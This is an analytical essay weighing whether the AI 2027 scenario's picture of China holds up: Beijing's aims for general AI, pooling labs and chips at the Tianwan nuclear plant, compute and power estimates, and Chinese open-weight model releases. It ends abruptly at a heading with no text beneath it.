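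The plan is still ambitious. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems. Beijing can want a dominant AI industry and better drones without believing that one model will soon be more intelligent than any person.

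China's proposals for global governance fit this reading. Beijing describes AI as an international public good, offers help to poorer countries and wants all states to help write the rules. None of the three texts proposes the deal with Washington that Beijing seeks in both endings of AI 2027, though Beijing could pursue one privately while promoting the United Nations in public.

### What "general AI" means in Chinese

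The Chinese term in the plan, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can mean AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system that only recognises faces or plays chess. The translation matters because the plan contains little else on the subject.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a more careful close reading, traces the Chinese term to a 2023 Politburo session and warns that it does not necessarily have the connotations of the English "AGI". A commenter in the *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* discussion points out that the same Chinese words have been in government AI plans since 2017. The newsletter High Capacity found that the Beijing city government used the term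 almost interchangeably with "AI" in a policy about ordinary support for computing, data and applications.

The best argument for the stronger meaning comes from ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. It argues that readers could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI in 2017, but that the new plan lists general AI separately from general-purpose large models. The drafters would not have needed both terms if they had only meant versatile chatbots. This makes the weaker translation harder to defend, but the drafters may just have wanted to cover research that does not rely on large language models.

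Even on the stronger meaning, the verb is weak, because the drafters wrote only that China should "explore" paths to general AI. EUCLERA's translation says "actively exploring", but the Chinese sentence contains no word for "actively". The State Council set percentage targets and deadlines for AI Plus, while the plan gives general AI no deadline, definition or lead agency. Chinese officials usually attach a number to a goal they want met, so this looks like permission to do research rather than an order to win a race.

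### The case that Beijing wants to spread AI

Many specialists read the plans as a bet on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, sums up the strategy as self-reliance and diffusion with a lot of hype. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing prioritizes broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the central government's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race misleading and adds that there was no sign of a big state investment in a general AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

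Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School argue that a better model does not by itself produce better factories, as Chen explains in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. They say a country also needs local governments that follow central guidance, state investors, manufacturers willing to try robots and a large home market, all of which China has. On this view, the main goal is diffusion, and language models are one of several areas in which countries compete to lead.

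Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is often cited for the same view, but he instead questions whether China is good at diffusion. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. This shortfall may be one reason Beijing sets adoption targets.

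Ding also argues that AI will change the balance of power slowly. In his study of more than ten general-purpose technologies, adoption always took a long time. Electricity transformed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. As a modern example, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a leader has no reason to stake everything on 2027.

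One of Ding's readers objected that he barely considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI 2027 depends on that process, which happens inside a single company and doesn't require farms or factories to adopt AI. Ding's history is therefore weak evidence about how fast OpenBrain could improve its models, but stronger evidence against the scenario's assumption that better models would transform economies and armies within a year or two. It also helps explain why a Chinese leader might not see the threat that the scenario's hawks describe.

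Provincial behaviour gives these arguments some support. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region of little importance to Chinese AI, declared that the region "cannot be absent" from the sector. Provinces have duplicated one another's projects and wasted money, as they did with solar panels and electric cars. Officials do this when the central government rewards them for using AI everywhere, and it is almost the opposite of the concentrated effort that AI 2027 describes.

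### The case for a race

The belief that China is racing towards general AI is most common in the United States. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's warning of an "AI arms race". Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that transformative AI would probably exist by 2028 and that the United States must defend its lead until then. Most of this material is about what Chinese labs can build and what would happen if they caught up, and much less of it is about what Xi believes.

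These companies also have an interest in the outcome. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology leaders, investors and foundations persuaded the Biden administration that it was in a race with China. The claim may still be true, but readers should ask for evidence from China.

In May 2025, researchers at CSET described a project in Wuhan that pursues general AI through embodiment, meaning that AI agents learn by acting in the physical world. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences began it in 2021 with Huawei and a local development zone, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. ChinaTalk describes a bottom-up movement in which more and more Chinese scientists see self-improving AI as a promising path to general AI. Most of them think it will need contact with the physical world, not just software that rewrites itself.

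This shows that parts of the Chinese state pay for research on general AI. It doesn't show that the Politburo expects general AI by 2027 or thinks that whoever builds it first will dominate. The Wuhan researchers are also looking for an alternative to scaling up language models, the method AI 2027's companies use to reach general AI. If Beijing did decide to race, it might back this work over a company like DeepCent.

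Chinese companies are openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has talked about pursuing general AI since at least 2024. High Capacity notes that Chinese AI leaders often talk about this goal, while officials rarely do. The companies' statements should be discounted somewhat. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles" and received congratulatory flowers from ByteDance and Z.ai. She argues that AGI is a business buzzword in that setting.

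Liang's case is also evidence about Xi's supposed distrust of software companies. Xi met him in 2025, and that April China passed a law that promised private companies stronger rights. The Wire China adds that after Chinese models matched Western ones in 2024, the government promoted the use of AI even harder. Xi had therefore begun to court AI companies at least a year before he does so in AI 2027. The companies' success seems to have drawn him in, and the result was more support for AI applications.

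Beijing's handling of American chips may be the most revealing evidence. Beijing reportedly blocked large-scale imports of the H200 even after Washington had approved sales. USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that the leadership had pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware but had not yet pressed them in the same way about how they trained models. Leaders who expected general AI within two years would probably have allowed in every chip they could get. Accepting slower progress now for independence later makes more sense if they expect the contest to last into the 2030s.

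### Who applied this to AI 2027

None of the specialists above was writing about AI 2027. Ding was attacking Anthropic's paper, and Chen and Rithmire were answering the general American idea of an AI race. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study from April 2025, did examine whether Beijing had "woken up" as the scenario predicts, and found the evidence ambiguous. It cited an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found no substantive proof that China was racing towards general AI, and the ChinaTalk debate, which it judged the sceptic had won. The article and the debate both predate the Five-Year Plan, but the plan does little to weaken the sceptic's case.

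### How quickly Beijing could change course

Chen gives the best reason not to rely too much on the current texts. He explains that once China's central leadership turns a technology into a national campaign, it can mobilise the whole government and much of society, sometimes recklessly. The decision comes as a political signal from the top, and its timing is hard for outsiders to predict. He also sees no contradiction between diffusion and general AI, since better models would help both. A government that had spent years building data centres and training engineers for AI Plus would have a head start if it decided to race.

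The conversion in AI 2027 could therefore happen quickly, and a shocking American model might set it off. But alarm doesn't have to lead to a race, because a frightened government may restrict its companies before it tries to make them faster. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* offers thought experiments about how Beijing might react to a Chinese model with hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the party introduces stricter licensing that tests models for cyber capabilities as well as political content. In another, a vice-premier hints that developers should share breakthrough models so that others can prepare for the damage they might do.

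AI 2027's account of China would gain strong support from a party or State Council document that sets a deadline for general AI, a named national project with a budget, an order to build the clusters that the plan only calls for studying, or a sudden willingness to import American chips in bulk. Another speech about winning at AI would add little, because Xi was already giving such speeches in April 2025.

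### How Chinese media covered AI 2027

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* took a different approach to the leadership's thinking, examining nine Chinese-language items from 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after AI 2027 came out. The items included a news article, a discussion thread, two videos and several blog posts. Many left out or softened the race between the United States and China, the theft of the weights and the Chinese AI that betrays its government.

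The news article appeared on two large platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, and its timeline of the scenario left out all the Chinese events. A 46-minute video excerpt from an interview with two of AI 2027's authors stopped before the part on the race with China. A writer on Tencent News cut the geopolitics but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that it had woken ahead of schedule.

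By the study's descriptions, four of the nine items almost completely left out the rivalry, one mentioned it briefly and four discussed it in some detail. One blogger covered the theft and the AI's betrayal but referred to China by a nickname. Another, whose post had 24 views, covered the theft and Taiwan under the title "A Science Fiction Article". The liveliest discussion was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where the thread had more than 155,000 views. Many participants complained that the scenario was biased against China, and some dismissed it as half science fiction or as an attempt to influence American policy.

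The study suggests that censorship might show how seriously Beijing takes general AI. If the leadership saw it as a matter of national security, one might expect censors to block foreign forecasts, tighten control of discussion at home and promote an official line. The AI 2027 website was still accessible in China without special software, which could mean that the leadership did not yet see general AI that way.

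That inference is weak, as the study partly admits. It warns against reading too much into the one mainstream article and could not determine whether writers, editors or officials made the cuts, though it considers self-censorship the most likely explanation. AI 2027 includes a coup against the Communist Party and a possible invasion of Taiwan, which a cautious Chinese writer would leave out whatever the leadership thought about AI. The accessible website is just as hard to interpret, because Chinese censors care most about material that could mobilise many people, and most of these items had few readers.

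The timing makes the coverage even less useful as a test. In AI 2027, China's leaders are still unconvinced in April 2025 and change their minds more than a year later, so even a perfect reading of their views in that first week could not have shown whether the forecast was right.

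## Judging whether Beijing would pool its labs and chips in one zone

Even a General Secretary who believed in general AI would still have to get rival companies to work together. In AI 2027 he manages it in about a year. The claim has five parts, and any of them could turn out true without the rest:

- The state orders companies to share their methods.
- The best researchers merge into one group under DeepCent.
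- More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a single site, rising to more than 90% by the end of 2026.
- The site is at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.
- All of this is largely complete by the summer of 2027.

The first three determine how strong the Chinese project is. The location matters mainly for electricity and security, and the timetable determines whether China benefits before the story's critical months.

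### What China has pooled before

The best-known precedent is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Chinese name for the nuclear, missile and space programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped until 1960, when it withdrew its experts. In late 1962 the party placed a committee of Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers above the ministries. China tested a bomb in October 1964, less than two years later. The missile programme, led by Qian Xuesen after his return from the United States, also drew engineers from all over the country. Many of the bomb's designers worked at a closed base in the highlands of Qinghai, and the physicist Wang Ganchang lived under a false name for 17 years.

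The guarded housing at Tianwan looks mild by comparison. But in the 1960s the state employed the physicists and owned the factories, so it had no shareholders or rival firms to deal with. Beijing also centralised decisions about the bomb programme without moving the work to one site. Engineers enriched uranium in Lanzhou, built the weapons in Qinghai and tested them in Xinjiang.

Some more recent cases were faster. In July 2014 China's three state-owned mobile operators set up a joint company, China Tower, and by October 2015 had agreed to hand it some 1.4 million phone masts. Two state-owned train makers merged in 2015, about six months after announcing the plan. A year is therefore a realistic time for combining companies that the state already owns, but Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private.

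The chip industry shows what can go wrong when the state picks companies to back. Since 2014 the government has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds for a national chip investment fund, which helped SMIC and the memory maker YMTC grow. But Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate that Beijing had treated as a champion, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through bankruptcy. In 2022 anti-corruption authorities investigated the fund's president and several colleagues. Local governments did worse; a district of Wuhan backed a 128-billion-yuan chip factory project that collapsed in 2020 without selling a chip. If Beijing gave one AI company most of the country's compute, it would risk choosing badly again.

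### Making companies share their methods

Beijing has already tried to make its internet companies pool something valuable, with poor results. In 2018 the central bank helped set up Baihang, a credit bureau whose shareholders included affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent. The bureau needed their records of who had borrowed and repaid, but both companies reportedly refused to share them. They gave way on many things after regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan. So the state can overcome the companies' resistance, but only when its leaders decide that the issue is worth a confrontation.

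Sharing research methods is harder to enforce than sharing loan records, because an official can count records but cannot easily tell whether a lab has held back its best training trick. However, Chinese labs already publish many of their methods along with their weights, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design very close to DeepSeek V3's. A sharing order would therefore mostly add unpublished details, such as failed experiments and data recipes. Sharing methods is probably the easiest of the five parts to bring about and the one that would change least.

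The case for a more centralised system comes from Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He was not writing about AI 2027, but he describes general AI as a top priority for a party apparatus that plans technology ever more centrally. In his account, success would let Beijing close the gap with American companies and tie the resulting models to the party's rules on how AI should behave. The second motive could lead Beijing to take control of the labs even if it saw no race.

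His evidence, though, shows the state setting up institutes alongside the companies. The city government and the science ministry back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has long argued against relying on ever larger language models, so the institute would be an awkward partner for DeepCent. The closest real counterpart to the Centralized Development Zone is the Wuhan project, in which a state lab, a chip company and a special district work together on general AI through embodiment. But it is a city project, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* lists none of the leading language-model companies among the project's founding partners.

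### Merging the researchers

AI labs with the same owner can merge quickly. Google combined its two main AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released their first joint model, Gemini, that December. Merging China's labs would be harder because they compete for the same users and engineers, and their ownership is complicated. Alibaba, for example, holds a large stake in Moonshot, but its Qwen models compete with Moonshot's Kimi. A merger would also have to value founders' shares, and many leading researchers have pay tied to their own company's success.

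The government's earlier attempt to organise the sector divided work among companies instead of pooling their labs. From 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" of AI companies and gave each a field to lead: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. Dividing the work avoids fights between companies, and Chinese industrial planners tend to do it when several strong firms already exist. They could do the same with general AI, assigning one lab to training data and another to hardware, without moving anyone to Tianwan.

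The AI Futures Project has itself given a reason to doubt the guarded housing in AI 2027. Replying to readers who stressed Chinese talent, it argued that tight security slows research, and said many researchers would quit if they had to work on a secure military base where they couldn't use phones. The zone would be much like that base, except that China can stop people from leaving the country and, in practice, from leaving a sensitive job. But it can't make them as productive as they were before, and AI 2027 allows for no such loss. In the story, DeepCent's only handicaps are its chips and its weaker models.

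### Sending the chips to one place

Beijing could direct chips more easily than people, at least while foreign chips are hard to get. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, and licensed and smuggled chips probably added about 200,000. Huawei therefore supplied about four-fifths of China's new compute, and Beijing could have sent those chips wherever it liked by giving an order to one company that is already close to the government. In AI 2027, that share comes from several channels at once, including large-scale smuggling, which would be much harder to steer.

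The trouble starts with what those chips would otherwise do. Dean expects China to devote 90% of its AI compute to developing general AI by the end of 2027, up from 20% in late 2024. The rest runs recommendation feeds, advertising and other services. By his figures, Chinese users had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and spent 950,000 of them on these other uses. At the end of 2027 they would have 13 million and spend 1.3 million on them. China's compute would grow 11 times while the part available to the rest of the economy grew 1.4 times. (Dean elsewhere gives the starting share for general AI as 40%, which would make it 1.8 times.)

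Pooling China's labs and chips in one zone would be very hard to reconcile with Beijing's current policy. The AI Plus programme's adoption targets rely on AI agents, which need chips to run. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes an industry that has moved rapidly from pilots to deployment across the whole economy, and a government that sees AI as general-purpose infrastructure. To fill the zone, Beijing would have to cut back its main AI policy halfway through and disappoint every ministry and province that had planned around it.

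Provinces have their own reasons to resist a single zone. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to move data processing from the crowded coast to places with cheap land and power. It named eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Data centres bring a poor province investment and tax revenue, and a reason to build more wind and solar farms. Qinghai was not among the eight hubs but is also building a computing industry. Wang (2026), in *绿色电力与绿色算力的“青海方案”* (on the "Qinghai plan" for green power and green computing), reports from a China Mobile data centre there that opened in 2015 and now has direct high-speed links to 14 major cities. The article presents Qinghai as a model for the national programme. A zone on the Jiangsu coast would pull chips back towards the east, against a policy that officials in western China have spent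 four years building on.

Beijing could not bring some chips into the zone at all. Between a quarter and a third of the compute that Chinese companies used at the end of 2025 was in rented data centres abroad. Smuggled chips belong to many buyers, some of whom would rather not tell the government what they have.

Even if Beijing overcame all this, it would have too few new chips to fill the zone on AI 2027's schedule. According to a note to AI 2027, the zone holds 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027, eight months after its founding. The national stock grows from 3 million to 5 million over that time, so the zone needs every new chip or many older ones moved from elsewhere. China's actual intake in 2026 was roughly 1.1 million, or about 700,000 over eight months. With full compliance, sending 80% of those to the zone would have supplied fewer than 600,000, little more than a quarter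 of its total.

### Tianwan's power

Tianwan is a real nuclear plant on the Yellow Sea near Lianyungang, in Jiangsu province. AI 2027 prematurely calls it the largest in the world. In mid-2026 it had six working reactors with a net capacity of 6.1 gigawatts. The seventh joined the grid on 8 October 2026 and the eighth should start commercial operation in 2027, according to Global Times' *Tianwan nuclear power plant Unit 7 in China-Russia cooperation project*. The plant will have the largest operating capacity in the world only when both are running, at 9.1 gigawatts before subtracting its own consumption, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Steam Supply* (2024).

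The table compares that capacity with what the zone would need. The third row is based on the power use of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the zone, H100-equivalents | 2 million | 5 million |
| Power in AI 2027 | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Power at Horinger's rate | 4.2 GW | 10.5 GW |
| Tianwan's net capacity | 7.3 GW | 7.3 GW, or 8.4 GW with unit 8 |

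On AI 2027's numbers, the plant is big enough. AI 2027 already assumes that the zone's chips use 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in February and 0.8 in August, about 45% more than Dean's world averages for 2026 and 2027. At Horinger's rate, the plant could still power the zone in February, but by August the zone would need more than the whole plant can produce. Newer Ascend chips should use less electricity per H100-equivalent than Horinger's rate implies, and the zone would also contain some Nvidia chips, so the true figure probably lies between the two rows.

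Tianwan's electricity is already in use, however. A load of 4 gigawatts running all year uses 35 terawatt-hours, half of the 70 or so that the plant should generate annually with all eight reactors. That output goes to the grid of East China, one of the most industrial regions in the world, and some of the steam from units 3 and 4 supplies heat. The owners are adding a 2-gigawatt solar farm on the tidal flats beside the plant, and SMM's *CNNC Begins Grid Connection for 2 GW Tidal Flat PV Project* (2026) gives the combined base a capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. But the solar farm's expected 2.2 terawatt-hours a year average only 250 megawatts, a small fraction of what the zone would draw. China has plenty of power elsewhere that Beijing could use to replace what the zone takes, but that would mean diverting it from other users.

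The plant's ownership is also an obstacle, but a much smaller one than merging private labs, because all three owners answer to governments. World Nuclear News' *Key commissioning tests completed at Tianwan 7* reports that the state nuclear company CNNC owns half, another state power company owns 30%, and Jiangsu Guoxin, which belongs to the province, owns 20%. Russia supplied the designs for six of the eight reactors, including the two that engineers are bringing into service while the zone is under construction. In AI 2027, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, so a security chief might not want the country's most secret laboratory next to a Russian-supplied building site.

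Nuclear plants are not yet a normal way to power Chinese AI. Ma and Yang (2025), who work for subsidiaries of CNNC, write in *核能与算力中心低碳协同发展模式初探* (a first look at developing nuclear power and computing centres together) that a data centre can buy nuclear electricity through the grid or take it directly from a plant, off the grid. They describe commercial efforts as still at an early stage and list obstacles in policy, law, technology, cost and the market. In March 2026 Lu Tiezhong, the chairman of CNNC's listed power subsidiary, was still proposing to a national advisory body that nuclear power become a backbone for computing (Zheng 2026, *Nuclear power eyed as backbone for surging energy needs of smart tech*). AI 2027 places the zone at his own company's plant only a few months later. In April 2026 *China explores nuclear power to drive AI* (Ma and Chen 2026) still described the country as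 exploring the idea.

Building AI clusters together with their power supply is now official Chinese policy. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) traces the policy to the government's annual work report in March 2026, which mandated that very large clusters grow in step with power infrastructure. The article's example is a data centre under the sea off Shanghai that runs on offshore wind. The policy supports AI 2027's idea that China would build its clusters alongside their power supply, but any large power source would satisfy it.

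China's history suggests it would prefer an inland site for security. From 1964 Mao moved much of the country's defence industry into the mountains because he thought the coast was too exposed to attack. A coastal zone at Tianwan would be within easy reach of American ships and submarines, and in AI 2027 the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres. Perhaps the strongest reason to choose Tianwan over a cheaper site in Inner Mongolia is that few presidents would bomb a building next to eight nuclear reactors. Still, the choice of Tianwan is the least likely of the five parts because it is so specific, and China could pool its chips somewhere else.

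### What had happened by late 2026

In AI 2027, by the end of 2026 one Chinese campus is training a new model, another is generating data for it and a third is running experiments. The real Chinese companies spent the year competing. Z.ai and MiniMax, another model developer, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January, so a forced merger would have to compensate their outside shareholders. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a new flagship model between April and July, and each claimed first place in some ranking. The companies could be sharing ideas secretly, but it would be hard to run a joint training programme while releasing three rival flagships in four months.

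Chips were going to several places as well. DeepSeek's planned Ascend site in Inner Mongolia comes closest to the concentration of chips that AI 2027 describes. By Epoch's conversion, its chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, a twenty-fifth of what the story's zone holds in February 2027. If a Chinese champion does emerge, it might start this way, with one company buying more and more of Huawei's best chips, with the government's approval, for a site that already has power.

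Beijing did use its power over the companies, mostly to keep things from leaving and foreign chips from coming in:

- **Chips.** By holding up imports of the H200, officials influenced what companies could buy without deciding who got it.
- **Travel.** In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States. Limits like these protect secrets. They don't bring the researchers together.
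- **Sales to foreigners.** In January 2026 the commerce ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders.
- **State stakes.** State-backed investors have held 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary since 2021 and of an Alibaba subsidiary since 2023, with a say in how each is run. City governments also buy into AI companies. Funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Z.ai within a few weeks of each other in 2025.

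State ownership can make pooling harder. For example, the cities that took stakes in Z.ai each wanted some of the company's business for themselves. A national takeover would have to undo these deals, although the central government could do so if it cared enough.

The companies also seem to be coping with the shortage of leading chips without a rescue. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the main Chinese AI conference, Alvin Wang Graylin treats the shortage as a problem the sector now manages. Companies that can still release models a few months behind American ones have little reason to ask the state to merge them, and the General Secretary has less reason to force them to merge.

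The timetable has therefore already slipped. Its start depends on a political decision that had not visibly been made, and the parts involving private companies would probably take longer than China Tower's 15 months. A Chinese leader who decided in 2027 to pool everything could put a sharing order into force within weeks and control Huawei's deliveries within months. Creating a working merged laboratory would take a year or two, unless a crisis frightened the companies into cooperating.

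### What pooling is worth

Pooling matters more to AI 2027 than any other Chinese policy, because it lets China stay close to America with a fifth as much compute. The AI Futures Project itself says that giving one project two-thirds of China's compute is an assumption that favours China.

The table shows how much depends on whether Beijing pools its labs and chips. Each lag is calculated from the compute ratio with the formula used to compare DeepSeek and OpenAI, assuming that the ratio has lasted long enough to take full effect.

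| Case | Chinese project's share | American leader's share | Ratio | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling as in AI 2027 | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 | 2–3 months |
| Half as much pooling | 5% | 15–20% | 3–4 | 5–7 months |
| An average member of China's big four, alone | 2% | 15–20% | 7.5–10 | 10–11 months |
| DeepSeek alone | 1% | 15–20% | 15–20 | 13–15 months |
| Both countries pool | 10% | 50% | 5 | 8 months |
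| Pooling as in AI 2027, with China's real chips in late 2026 | 4% | 15–20% | 4–5 | 6–8 months |

The estimated lags are too long, since real Chinese labs trail by less than the formula predicts from their compute, but the differences between the rows are more useful. Pooling brings the project about eleven months closer to the American leader than DeepSeek would be alone, and about eight months closer than a company of Alibaba's or ByteDance's size. The second comparison is fairer because China's four biggest technology companies together own 8 or 9% of the world's compute, and one of them could pull ahead of the others without any order from the state.

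So if Beijing would never merge its labs, China is weaker in the story and the American lead is longer. A critic who makes this objection will find it hard to argue that AI 2027 also underrates China. Max Harms is consistent, because he expects China to reach parity through centralisation. Someone who expects China to catch up through open competition has to argue that merging would do harm, because rival labs try more ideas than a single lab and the state may back the wrong one. That could well be true, but by this calculation the harm would have to set the merged lab back about eight months to cancel the gain in compute.

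Two rows show limits on what Beijing could gain. The 50% case is based on a contingency plan in AI 2027, in which the American government seizes the trailing companies' data centres and gives them to OpenBrain. A visible Chinese merger would be the best argument in Washington for doing that, and China would end up further behind than before the Americans responded. The last row takes China's share of owned compute in late 2026, about 6%, and pools two-thirds of it, as AI 2027 does. China would then have made all the sacrifices of the story's nationalisation and be six to eight months behind, which is roughly where its separate companies already are.

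## Comparing China's open-weight releases with the scenario's closed champion

The pooled Chinese project in AI 2027 is closed to outsiders, but DeepCent stands in for companies that publish many of their best models for anyone to download. The main story gives little sign of this openness, but Dean's security supplement discusses it and predicts when and why it would end.

Dean makes separate forecasts for weights and algorithmic secrets. He expected Chinese companies to spend little on protecting weights until 2026, because DeepSeek was China's leader and published its models. In mid-2026, when the state starts to unify the companies, it also starts to pay for their security, mainly because it fears American cyberattacks will sabotage the project.

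Openness leaves Chinese secrets exposed for longer. Dean thinks China has no reason to give it up until its algorithms reach the frontier and it begins to worry about helping the United States, which he places after the theft of Agent-2. Until then he rates the protection of Chinese secrets at level two of five, enough to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. By mid-2027 the project has divided its staff into separate groups, watches them closely and has reached level four, which should withstand the ordinary operations of foreign intelligence agencies.

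Dean's forecast for weights implies that Chinese companies stop publishing their strongest models around mid-2026, although he gives no date for the last open release. A government has no reason to guard a file that anyone can download. Under his forecast for secrets, the companies could keep publishing research into 2027.

### What Chinese companies publish and what they keep

DeepSeek still releases the weights of the best model it sells. It released V4.1 Flash on 10 September and reported that the model outperforms V4 Pro, its previous flagship (DeepSeek, 2026). Since 14 September it has answered requests for V4 Pro with the new model, and it will do so until V4.1 Pro is ready. V4.1 Flash's weights are under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026), so anyone can run the model without paying DeepSeek.

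Moonshot is nearly as open. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it did. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's own licence, which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes, lets users modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. The largest products built on it must display the model's name.

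Alibaba has changed direction more than once. It published Qwen models from 2023 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), every frontier release from then until April 2026 was also closed. In August Alibaba announced that it would publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max within about a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max but not for the previous winter's models. Alibaba says that smaller open versions will follow.

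China's AI industry has never been fully open, with several strong companies that publish their models' weights and a few large ones that mostly sell access. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Xiaomi publishes those of its MiMo models. In April, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* listed Tencent's and Baidu's flagship language models as closed, along with Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo and the leading video models of ByteDance and Kuaishou.

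### How many people abroad use them

The developers' site Hugging Face counted more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Alibaba says developers have built more than 300,000 models on Qwen.

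Downloads are a poor measure of users. Software that fetches a model again each time it starts adds to the count, and a small model that runs on a laptop counts as much as a flagship. Jordamøn puts Qwen's total downloads up to January 2026 at about 1 billion. Automated downloads probably account for much of a jump to 3 billion in the next half-year.

There is less evidence about what companies use, but it is more informative. Thorbecke's *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* reports that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also reports that a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that, among start-ups pitching to the firm that use open-source AI, about 80% use Chinese models. Jordamøn applies the 80% figure to all American start-ups, which is a much broader claim and less plausible. In August, Chinese models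 also held eight of the top ten places on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models.

### Why companies give models away

Publishing a model brings in customers indirectly. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who start with a free Qwen model on their own machines later need to rent computing power, which Alibaba sells, for their finished products. For a smaller company, a good open model is the cheapest way to become known abroad. Few foreign developers would have paid to try an unknown Beijing start-up's model in 2024.

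Reputation helps with hiring, since researchers like to publish. Thorbecke describes open-source culture as a pipeline for Chinese talent and notes that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, is one of the few large Western sites still accessible in China. She also sees a competitive motive, because free models that are nearly as good make it harder for American companies to earn back what they spend on data centres.

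Open weights also help a country that is short of chips. DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's AI compute, so it cannot serve every customer who might want its models. The Chinese version of its September announcement invites anyone with about 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to contact the company about running V4.1 Flash at large scale. Customers can then use the model on other operators' chips, though those operators may also collect the fees.

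Sharing also saves compute in training. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the later training that turned its V3 model into R1. A lab that starts from a rival's published model likewise skips the most expensive stage. Chinese companies therefore already get some of the benefit that AI 2027 attributes to a state-ordered merger, although their chips are still spread among them.

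Chinese officials encourage open-weight releases. The 15th Five-Year Plan has a line about promoting open-source systems, and state media have begun to describe Chinese modernisation as "open-source". But ChinaTalk points out that little money has followed, and it doubts that the state would spend the billions needed to subsidise open models.

### What could end it

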